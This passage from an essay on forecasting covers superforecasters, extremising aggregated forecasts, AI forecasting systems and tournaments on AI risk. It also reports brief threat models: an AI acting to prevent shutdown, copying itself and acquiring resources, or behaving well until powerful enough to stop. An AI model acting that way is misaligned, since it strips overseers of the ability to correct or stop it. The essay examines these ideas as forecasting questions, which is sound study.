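Part of that first gap was luck, because the project chose the superforecasters using the same scores that showed the gap. But their lead grew in the second year, when luck alone would have returned them to the average, and in a typical year about 70 percent of them stayed in the top 2 percent. They had better teammates by then, so the wider lead does not reflect individual skill alone, but such persistence is hard to explain without skill. Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell 300 days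 ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

The project's combined forecasts did better still. Tetlock and Gardner write that these forecasts beat IARPA's control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams.

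### Pushing an average away from 50 percent

The project's best forecasts came from weighting people's answers, averaging them and then making the average more extreme. Suppose three people estimate the chance that two countries will sign a treaty by December. The weights here are invented:

| | Forecast | Weight for past accuracy | Weight for recency | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatima | 0.80 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
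| George | 0.65 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hana | 0.50 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Fatima has the best record, so her forecast counts for more. Hana has not updated hers for weeks, so it counts for less. The weighted average is (3 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.65 + 1 × 0.50)/6 = 0.70, compared with a plain average of 0.65.

The last step, called extremising, moves this average p away from 50 percent:

extremised forecast = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

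If a is 1, the forecast stays the same, and values of a above 1 push it towards 0 or 1. With p = 0.70 and a = 2.5, the formula gives 0.410/(0.410 + 0.049), or about 0.89.

The combined forecast can correctly be more confident than any of the three forecasters, because each may have evidence the others lack. Suppose everyone starts at 50 percent, and each person then finds a separate piece of evidence that alone would justify 70 percent. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so two pieces give odds of 49 to 9, or 84 percent, and three give 343 to 27, or 93 percent. The formula raises the odds to the power a, so a is the number of separate pieces of evidence the group holds, and 2.5 is a compromise between two and three.

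If all three people had read the same newspaper article, they would have only one piece of evidence between them. The right value of a would then be 1, and extremising would make the forecast less accurate. When events happen 70 percent of the time, a forecast of 0.70 has an average Brier score of 0.21. A forecast of 0.89 scores about 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. Teams that have already pooled their evidence should therefore need less extremising than strangers who work alone.

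In 2014, Jonathan Baron, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues gave a further reason for extremising. Someone who ought to say 97 percent can err downwards by 20 points but cannot err upwards by more than 3, so random errors pull the mean, but not the median, towards 50 percent.

The extremising formula can badly understate the risk of rare disasters because it treats 50 percent as the starting point. If 1 percent of plants have a serious accident, and two inspectors each find a different fault in one plant, each might raise their estimate from 1 to 5 percent. Each fault then multiplies the odds by about 5.2, so if the faults are independent evidence, the combined estimate should be about 22 percent. The inspectors' average is 5 percent, and extremising it with a = 2 gives 0.28 percent, about 80 times too low. Extremising from the base rate would fix this, but a new technology often has no agreed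 base rate. A value of a that worked on IARPA's questions therefore doesn't show how to combine estimates of an unprecedented catastrophe.

### Superforecasters against experts

In 2015, Seth Goldstein and colleagues published a comparison of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts with those of American intelligence analysts, who had their own prediction market. The analysts traded contracts that paid out if an event happened, so the price served as a probability. The project's best combined forecast was clearly more accurate than this market. The popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 percent, even though the analysts could read classified information, predates this study and goes back to a 2013 *Washington Post* column that relied on an unnamed source.

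The research consultancy Arb Research argued in its 2022 review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, that much of this gap came from how each side combined its forecasts. The analysts' market seemed to have little trading, while the project combined its forecasts with its best-performing formula. When the project's own volunteers traded in a market, they did about as well as the analysts. Arb Research found only one study that compared a crowd of skilled forecasters with a crowd of experts. In that unpublished study of infectious disease, the forecasters did about 3 percent better.

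Even a fairer contest would have to account for how participants are selected. Superforecasters are chosen for scoring best among several thousand people, and experts are rarely chosen that way. An expert may therefore lose to them because he or she is only average among experts. Cooke's test questions could identify the best experts, so that the best of both groups could be compared. But famous experts have little reason to take part. Tetlock and Gardner, in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, point out that everyone expects a big-name pundit to win, so the best the pundit can hope for is the equivalent of a tie.

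On short-range political questions, the evidence supports relying on well-combined forecasts from a group of proven forecasters over the judgement of a single prominent expert. It doesn't show that generalists can forecast well without specialists' work. A superforecaster asked about reactor accidents would start with failure rates that engineers had measured, and any mistake in those rates would affect the forecast.

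### How far ahead anyone can see

Most of the project's questions closed within a year, while many worries about new technology are about what could happen over decades. In Tetlock's first study, experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The experts had forecast which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which would see their borders change.

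Specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but they did no better on border changes, where accuracy also fell faster over time. The spread of a weapon is a technological risk, so this evidence is unusually relevant, and it favours specialists, whom Tetlock's earlier work had made seem dispensable. But the researchers chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance, and the forecasters could draw on decades of history in which several countries had already built nuclear weapons.

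### AI forecasting systems

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now enter the same contests. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe one of the better documented forecasting systems, from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents search the news independently, and each produces a probability. A supervising agent looks for disagreements between them, runs more searches to settle these and gives a combined forecast. The system then extremises this forecast (moves it further from 50 percent) because language models tend to hedge, giving perhaps 60 percent when the evidence supports 85.

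Alur and colleagues tested the system on past questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The system's Brier score was 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median and 0.145 for the public's. On harder questions from busy prediction markets it scored 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111, but combining the two forecasts beat either alone. In tests on past questions, a search may return an article written after the event. Alur and colleagues tried to block such leaks but estimated that 1.65 percent of search results still leaked information. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, the forecasting website Metaculus explains why it distrusts claims of parity based on such tests.

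Metaculus runs its own contests on events that have not yet happened. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots and hides the humans' answers from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse:

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear human win |
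|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the humans' probability for it. The bots would score about −20 if they gave that outcome a 57 percent chance and the humans gave it 70 percent. A score of −0.26 would mean the two forecasts were almost identical.

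The spring result is based on 99 questions, and Metaculus puts the plausible range at −4.87 to 2.37, so the humans may still have been slightly better. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot in the spring, and four of the ten did so in the summer. The bots came much closer to the professionals as a team than as individuals, which suggests that they gained more from averaging than the professionals did. But adding weaker bots lowered the team's score, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer scored −12.08.

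Different models also benefit more than copies of one model from reading one another's reasoning. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 questions, read one another's reasoning and then forecast again. When the models came from three companies and all had the same information, their error fell by about 4 percent, but three copies of one model did not improve. Schneider and Schramm suspect that copies make the same mistakes, which would fit Kohli's finding that nine models were worth about two independent votes.

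In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, though this does not show that they are equal. The institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, and it compares them with newer systems by a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable each year.

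Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters of 2024 had worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, without the teamwork that the project had found so useful. The company also suspects that some systems copy market prices, since one earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute, but both points are sound. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested on the benchmark had reliably beaten the market price supplied with the question. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. If that is right, the two sides may be at parity on these questions partly because both stay close to the market price.

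A bot won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, against hundreds of entrants, and other bots came second and fifth. In July, forecasters on the site had given a bot victory only a 15 percent chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Luck matters in a contest of about fifty questions, and the Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Still, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best humans, and by August 2026 he had changed his mind. He writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the systems are now close, though he works with a company that builds one.

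ForecastBench, the professional contests and the cup have different weaknesses, but all three suggest that AI systems forecast about as well as skilled humans on questions that resolve within a few months. The practical difference is in price and speed, since a superforecasting team can charge more than $10,000 and take a week, while an AI system costs a few dollars and takes minutes.

### Conditional, causal and long-range questions

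People who manage a technological risk usually need conditional forecasts as well as the chance of an event. For example, a regulator may ask how likely an accident is if it licenses a new reactor. If the regulator refuses the licence, nobody can score the forecast. Astral Codex Ten, citing conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them around 2025. The institute is preparing a new test.

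Causal questions are harder still. Licensed reactors might have fewer accidents because licensing makes them safer, or because regulators only license designs that were already safe. A conditional forecast can be perfectly accurate without separating these explanations. Nobody can replay a real decade with and without the licence, so the institute's researchers are using a computer strategy game, Freeciv. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Success at this would be encouraging, although a new technology may not follow fixed rules as the game does.

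AI systems are too new to have a track record on long-range forecasts. Astral Codex Ten asked one for the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It read 212 sources in five minutes and answered 7 percent. Another system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. Their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right, because all three could draw on the same published research, and nobody can check the forecasts for years.

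Skilled forecasters, both human and artificial, have also done poorly at predicting progress in AI itself, repeatedly expecting too little. They may have made one large mistake that affected many related questions, in which case their usual accuracy could return. Or AI may be a field where foxes, who start from a base rate and adjust slightly, do worse than hedgehogs, who follow one big idea, in this case that more computing power keeps producing more capable systems.

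## AI experts against superforecasters, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and domain experts the same questions about how likely AI was to kill much or all of humanity. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also covered nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run it, describes its origins in Rodriguez and Harris's podcast episode *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The best-known estimates of such risks were the judgement of one man, the philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Karger and his colleagues wanted to know what a large group would think after months of argument over precisely defined questions.

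### Four months of argument

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Some accounts swap the two numbers, which can't be right because 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI risk. The experts came from several fields, and about 30 specialised in AI.

Participants first made their forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team read other teams' conclusions. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them in writing. They wrote more than five million words and gave the questions far more thought than AI researchers can be expected to give a survey.

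An AI catastrophe meant AI causing the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. AI extinction meant AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
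| AI extinction | Domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The two groups' median estimates of 6 percent and 1 percent are for human extinction from any cause. People sometimes quote them as estimates of extinction caused by AI, as Karger does at one point in the interview.

The experts and the superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004 percent, probably because the geological record provides a base rate. They disagreed about risks that have no base rate. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pandemics, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is.

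The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed partly about the speed of progress. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. They disagreed much more about the consequences. The experts gave a 25 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2 or 3 percent.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before this assumption and six times after it, so the superforecasters' slower timelines explain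 only a little of the gap.

The rest of the argument was about whether a capable AI would want to kill people and whether it could. Hadshar's summary of the team discussions includes the objection that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to spend the effort hunting them down. Others replied that an AI might act first to stop people from shutting it down, and that it would need to succeed only once.

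Both groups still gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. Superforecasters ranked AI second, behind nuclear weapons, only when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks.

### Scoring forecasts for 2100

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions that resolve after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The organisers could score those predictions for accuracy as soon as the forecasts were in. The superforecasters' median for AI catastrophe was 2.13 percent, so a participant who had predicted that their median would be 3 percent would score better than one who had predicted 15 percent.

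Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, explain why reciprocal scoring might reward accuracy. In their basic version, organisers randomly divide elite forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. If the other team is trying hard to find the right answer, a team can predict that median well by giving its own best estimate of the answer. They argue that with rules against collusion and lazy guessing, honest effort is the only stable strategy. They still treat the method as an imperfect proxy that deserves trust only where it also predicts real events. On short-range questions, reciprocal scores and ordinary accuracy are highly correlated.

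Participants with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a median estimate of 0.24 percent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3 percent among all the AI experts. The median among the top fifth of superforecasters was 0.088 percent.

The superforecasters' advantage in predicting other participants' forecasts is weak evidence that their lower estimates are more accurate. People often assume that others think as they do. If everyone in the tournament had done so, those whose own estimates were closest to the medians would have scored best, whatever the true risk. The advantage also came entirely from superforecasters predicting one another, since both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent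 a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

Reciprocal scoring also cannot reveal a mistake that everyone shares. In 1934 it would have rewarded physicists for predicting that their colleagues doubted atomic power. Szilard had heard those doubts in person and might have earned an excellent score, but that score would not have been evidence of whether any element released two neutrons.

### Why so few people changed their minds

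The organisers offered money for persuading others, yet the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for confirming evidence when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. In support, it notes that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These believers also overestimated how worried other people were.

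That pattern also has a more innocent interpretation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable should make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. If people mainly seek confirmation, that explains the superforecasters' stubbornness just as well as the experts'.

Some participants blamed the format in the discussion below the institute's announcement. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous teammates, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another doubted that comment threads could ever settle such complicated questions. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

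The experts were also an unusual group. About 42 percent of them, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger to humanity. AI researchers who dismissed the subject were unlikely to volunteer for months of discussion about it. The median of 12 percent therefore comes from 30 people who agreed to take part, and may be well above the median for the whole field.

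The format of a question can affect estimates more than the choice of respondents. In a separate survey, members of the public who answered in odds, such as 1 in a million, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect in the tournament, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to thinking about probabilities. But even a hundredth of that effect would be larger than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

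### The first 38 results

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute published the scores that September and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened on four measures:

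| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The olympiad is an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Yudkowsky had a bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano on the same achievement. If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50 percent would score. Participants last revised their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but both groups had discussed how quickly AI was improving.

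Across all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts did worse on questions outside AI, partly because they overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about their own subjects as well as their knowledge.

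Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. The result is a reason to start short-range forecasts from the current trend, though forecasts of human extinction have no such trend to start from.

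The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. It was probably slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but no more accurate than extending the trend. Because nearly everyone underestimated progress on the AI benchmarks, the median did too.

Participants' accuracy in forecasting events up to 2024 had almost no correlation with their views on any long-run risk up to 2100. It therefore could not show whose long-range estimates to trust, which the organisers had hoped it would, and the results cannot justify dismissing either camp as bad forecasters.

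They also don't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging long-run risk. With only 38 questions, luck makes up much of anyone's score, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. If luck accounted for nine-tenths of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.13, which could easily go undetected in a sample of 169 people.

### How far to discount the superforecasters

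Anyone who trusted the superforecasters about AI in 2022 now has a reason to trust them less, but it is hard to say how much less. One measure is the ratio of the probabilities the two groups gave to the four AI outcomes. The experts gave the actual olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65, so if the outcomes were independent, anyone who had thought the two groups equally good at forecasting AI progress should now favour the experts by 65 to 1.

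The four outcomes were plainly not independent, since the same language models improved on all of these tests for much the same reasons. If the outcomes amount to one surprise, the ratio is nearer 3 to 1, which is a reason to lean towards the experts but not to ignore the superforecasters.

Both ratios concern the speed of progress, so they are not enough on their own to justify raising the superforecasters' estimates of danger. Part of the superforecasters' reasoning in 2022 was that AI might stop improving as developers made it larger. Their own conditional answers give an idea of how their estimates would change if that was wrong. A superforecaster who became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070 would raise the probability of AI extinction from roughly 0.2 percent to 1 percent, still well below the experts' 6 percent on the same assumption. Raising it further would require evidence that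 the superforecasters are also wrong about what advanced AI would do, which benchmark scores do not provide.

One reader of the tournament's results made a different argument for higher estimates of AI risk. He noted that some of the strongest performers in other forecasting contests, including the team Samotsvety and the crowd at Metaculus, gave higher estimates than the average superforecaster. He admitted that the sample was tiny and that he might have noticed the pattern because he agreed with these forecasters. The institute concluded more cautiously that short-range accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-range estimates are most credible.

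### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. It recruited 11 participants who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning roughly extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and 11 who were seriously concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recruited through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Because the institute chose participants who disagreed, their estimates show how the two camps reason but don't represent the views of experts in general.

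For eight weeks the participants read, wrote and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median risk estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the discussions. According to the institute's summary of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, each side could describe the other's arguments well by the end, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

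The participants also looked for cruxes, which here were questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. If this happened, the sceptics would raise their estimate of catastrophe from about 0.1 to 1 percent. But they gave it only about a 1 percent chance. For their current 0.1 percent to be consistent with these answers, their estimate after a negative result must be x, where:

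0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x = 0.1%

This gives an x of about 0.09 percent. By their own figures, a typical sceptic therefore had a 99 percent chance of barely changing their mind. The concerned group would become less worried if years of progress passed without such a finding, but they too would move only part of the way. One of the top cruxes was likely to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the groups by 1.2 percentage points.

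The most common topics in public debate, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, were poor cruxes. The concerned group cared more about progress in making AI systems do what people intend, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. For both groups, one highly informative question was whether their peers would change their minds. Following peers is reasonable if they examine the evidence for themselves, but it could also start an information cascade.

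The two groups agreed on much more than their risk estimates for 2100 suggest. Sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95 percent of economically relevant mental tasks. Sceptics put the chance of a severe outcome over the next thousand years, including extinction or a large fall in population or well-being, at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. The groups differed much more on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among sceptics.

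The institute traces these dates to different starting points. The sceptics took the outside view that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group also started from an outside view, but their comparison was with the many species that died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust an argument with many steps.

In the comments on the summary, one reader suggested that anyone predicting a break with the past needs a long argument, while sceptics can simply point out that nothing similar has happened before. Another agreed but thought the result still counted heavily against the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people who were selected for their accuracy and had less to lose by changing their minds. Both have a point, but the second reader gives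 the sceptics' record too much weight. They had earned it on short-range political questions, and the superforecasters of 2022 had done worse than the experts on AI progress. An argument is less likely to be right if it fails to persuade good judges, but that failure is weaker evidence when the judges have never shown that they can recognise a correct argument on the subject.

### The expert panel in 2026

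The institute has since set up a larger and more regular survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who answer new questions every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. Because the panel is ongoing, the institute can repeat questions to see whether opinions have changed.

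Such results are easy to misread. One question asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would later describe AI progress. The institute corrected its launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers objected that it had misdescribed the answers. An expected share of panellists is different from a probability, because someone who expects 20 percent of them to call progress "rapid" may be almost certain that most won't.

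In spring 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive, under a demanding definition that required a system to outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, which defined advanced AI differently, the superforecasters' date was 14 years later than the experts'. Superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower progress than experts do.

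The next survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about risk. Panellists considered two versions of the world in 2030. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe in each:

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
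|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Panellists put the risk by 2050 and by 2100 five times as high in the rapid world, and the risk by 2030 about twelve times as high. Their main reason was that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of global catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid world, compared with about 30 percent in the slow one.

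Even the 10 percent figure is below the 12 percent that AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. Experts have not necessarily become less worried, because the 2022 figure came from 30 volunteers with strong links to effective altruism, while the panel is much larger and may represent the field better. The difference suggests that an expert median depends heavily on who counts as an expert.

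On smaller disasters, superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts. They gave a 70 percent chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62 percent among experts and 35 percent among the public. Both groups thought such an event, if it happened, was as likely to come before the end of 2035 as after. Multiplying the medians gives a rough chance of 31 to 35 percent by the end of 2035, so people can check this warning within a decade. The most commonly expected events were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

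Both groups also gave a 50 percent chance that US, British or EU authorities would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that governments would soon intervene and still been wrong on the question as written.

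### Risk forecasts made by AI

AI systems now also forecast the dangers of AI. In the *Financial Times* in September 2026, the columnist Tim Harford described the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock. Its AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses ranging from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds to the death of 10 percent of the world's population. They put the chance that AI will cause a loss of the largest size below 0.5 percent by 2030 and below 5 percent by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5 percent by 2050.

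These figures are broadly in line with the expert panel's 1 to 5 percent by 2050, but the agreement adds little evidence. The AI systems have access to the panel's published results and most of what the experts have read. Their good scores in forecasting contests also come from questions that resolve within months rather than decades.

Harford doubts that exchanging probabilities of doom is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI. He recalls a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not consider whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Even with a perfect forecast, they would not have known what to build. Similarly, a regulator who learns that the risk of AI catastrophe is 3 percent cannot tell from that number whether to guard against cyberattacks, engineered diseases or a system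 that resists shutdown.

He sees more promise in forecasts of smaller losses, because people can observe these and may learn something from them about larger ones. Feynman used the shuttle's near failures in the same way, but those included leaks in the same kind of seal whose failure later destroyed Challenger. Counting cyberattacks and infrastructure faults can help estimate the risk of larger accidents with the same causes, but it would give little warning of an AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to stop.

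## Individual forecasters of AI and their records

Public arguments about AI risk focus on famous individuals more often than on panels. People quote Geoffrey Hinton or Yann LeCun and ask whether someone with that record should be believed. These records are harder to judge than tournament scores because these people did not all answer the same questions, and many of their best-known predictions had no probability or deadline.

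### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano gave probabilities on the same question in November 2021, while arguing about whether AI would transform the world suddenly or gradually. Christiano, who mostly reasons by extending trends, expected the world's output to double over four years before it ever doubled in one. Yudkowsky expected a jump, partly because humans had pulled far ahead of other apes in a short time by evolutionary standards. They had trouble finding a bet because both expected much the same events until late in the process. They settled on whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16 percent or higher, and Christiano put it at 8 percent.

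In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so the likelihood ratio is 0.16/0.08, or 2. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If no system had reached gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour.

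The result is weak evidence about either man's skill as a forecaster. Both thought gold unlikely, and their Brier scores of about 0.71 and 0.85 are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 percent would have scored. If each system had lost one more point, neither would have won gold, and the ranking of the two men would have reversed. Christiano had also given a 4 percent chance to the narrower claim that an AI would solve the olympiad's hardest problem, and both systems failed on the hardest problem of 2025.

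It is possible to calculate how many such questions would separate the two forecasters. If events happen at a rate q and a rival says r, each question adds, on average,

q × ln(q/r) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − r))

to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the person who said q. With q at 0.16 and r at 0.08, this is about 0.034. Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, so it would take about 87 independent questions. Bolder forecasts need fewer. About 33 questions would separate someone who correctly says 80 percent from a rival who says 60. Hardly anyone famous for a view on AI has left 33 independent forecasts with probabilities attached.

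### Garfinkel on deferring to Yudkowsky

Many people who work on AI safety give great weight to Yudkowsky's warnings. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, writing as bmg (2022), argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that they give them too much. He listed past predictions by Yudkowsky and considered two of them fairly clear-cut failures. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, by about 2010, and thought it likely to wipe out humanity. A little later he thought his own small team had a substantial chance of building human-level AI before 2010.

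Garfinkel considered a third example more disputable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky was highly confident that one project could leap far ahead of the rest of the world without needing much computing power. Since then, progress has depended on enormous amounts of computing power, and several companies have stayed close to one another in capability. But Yudkowsky has argued that AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself for a few days, fitted his side better than Hanson's.

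Readers replied that Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the two clear-cut mistakes and had since rejected his early views. That is a good reason to discount the mistakes, though anyone who does so should discount his early successes too. The nanotechnology prediction is more relevant than, say, a wrong guess about an election because, like his current warning, it was about a technology he thought likely to wipe out humanity.

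Another objection was that the list left out what Yudkowsky got right, and that nobody had searched his critics' old writings as thoroughly. Garfinkel himself had called the examples cherry-picked. They show that Yudkowsky has been confidently wrong, which is enough to undermine near-total deference to him, but they don't show how often he has been right. They also don't show that his current argument is unsound, but Garfinkel's case was about how far people should trust that argument without checking it.

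### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

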